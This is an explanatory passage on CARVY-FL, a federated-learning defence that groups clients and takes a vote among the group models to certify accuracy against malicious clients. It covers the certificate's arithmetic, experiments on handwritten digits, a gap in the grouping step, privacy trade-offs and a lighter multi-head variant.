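*CARVY-FL* also divides clients into groups, but it doesn't try to find the attackers. Each group trains its own model, and the models vote on every prediction. Since each client belongs to one group, a malicious client can corrupt at most one vote.

This makes it possible to calculate certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote will classify correctly whatever $m$ malicious clients do. Each attacker can move one vote from the correct class to a rival, which reduces the lead by two. The attackers therefore cannot change a correct prediction if the lead is more than $2m$ votes, or if it is exactly $2m$ and the correct class wins ties. For example, if 15 of 20 models correctly classify an image as a 3 and the other five classify it as an 8, the lead is ten votes. Five attackers could produce a tie, but 3 would still win because ties go to the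 lower-numbered class.

An earlier method, FLCert, assigns clients to groups at random. When clients have very different data, some groups have no examples of certain classes and vote badly. CARVY-FL instead mixes different kinds of clients in each group. All clients first train for one epoch and send their updates to the server, which clusters the clients by how similar their updates are. The server then builds each group by taking one client from every cluster.

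The experiments used a small network and 100 clients, each of which had data from only two of the ten classes. On handwritten digits, with 50 examples per client, accuracy without attackers was 90.2% with CARVY-FL and 89.7% with random groups. CARVY-FL kept certified accuracy above 80% with up to five malicious clients, and random groups did so with up to two. The certified accuracy of an ordinary single model fell to nearly zero with one malicious client.

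CARVY-FL lost its advantage in some tests with ten or eleven attackers. The researchers had placed each attacker in a different group, so ten attackers controlled half of the 20 votes. Random assignment put some attackers in the same group, so they were spread across 8.7 groups on average.

The certificate also has a gap because the groups depend on updates that clients send. A malicious client can affect only one vote once the groups are fixed, but it might change how the server groups other clients by falsifying its first update. Random grouping isn't vulnerable to this because it doesn't use the updates.

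Clustering also conflicts with privacy, because the server must see each client's individual update and relies on it to reveal which classes the client has. On handwritten digits, clustering identified the clients' types correctly in every trial. The experiments did not use secure aggregation. A server could add it after forming the groups, when it needs only each group's total. If the groups were random, the server could use secure aggregation from the start.

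Training and running 20 heads takes far less computation and storage than training and running 20 full networks. In the sketch federation, the 20 heads would take up about 1 MB, and the backbone would process each image only once. But each head would learn from far fewer clients. If only one hospital has cases of a rare disease, only one of the 20 heads will learn to recognize the disease, and the other 19 will outvote that head.
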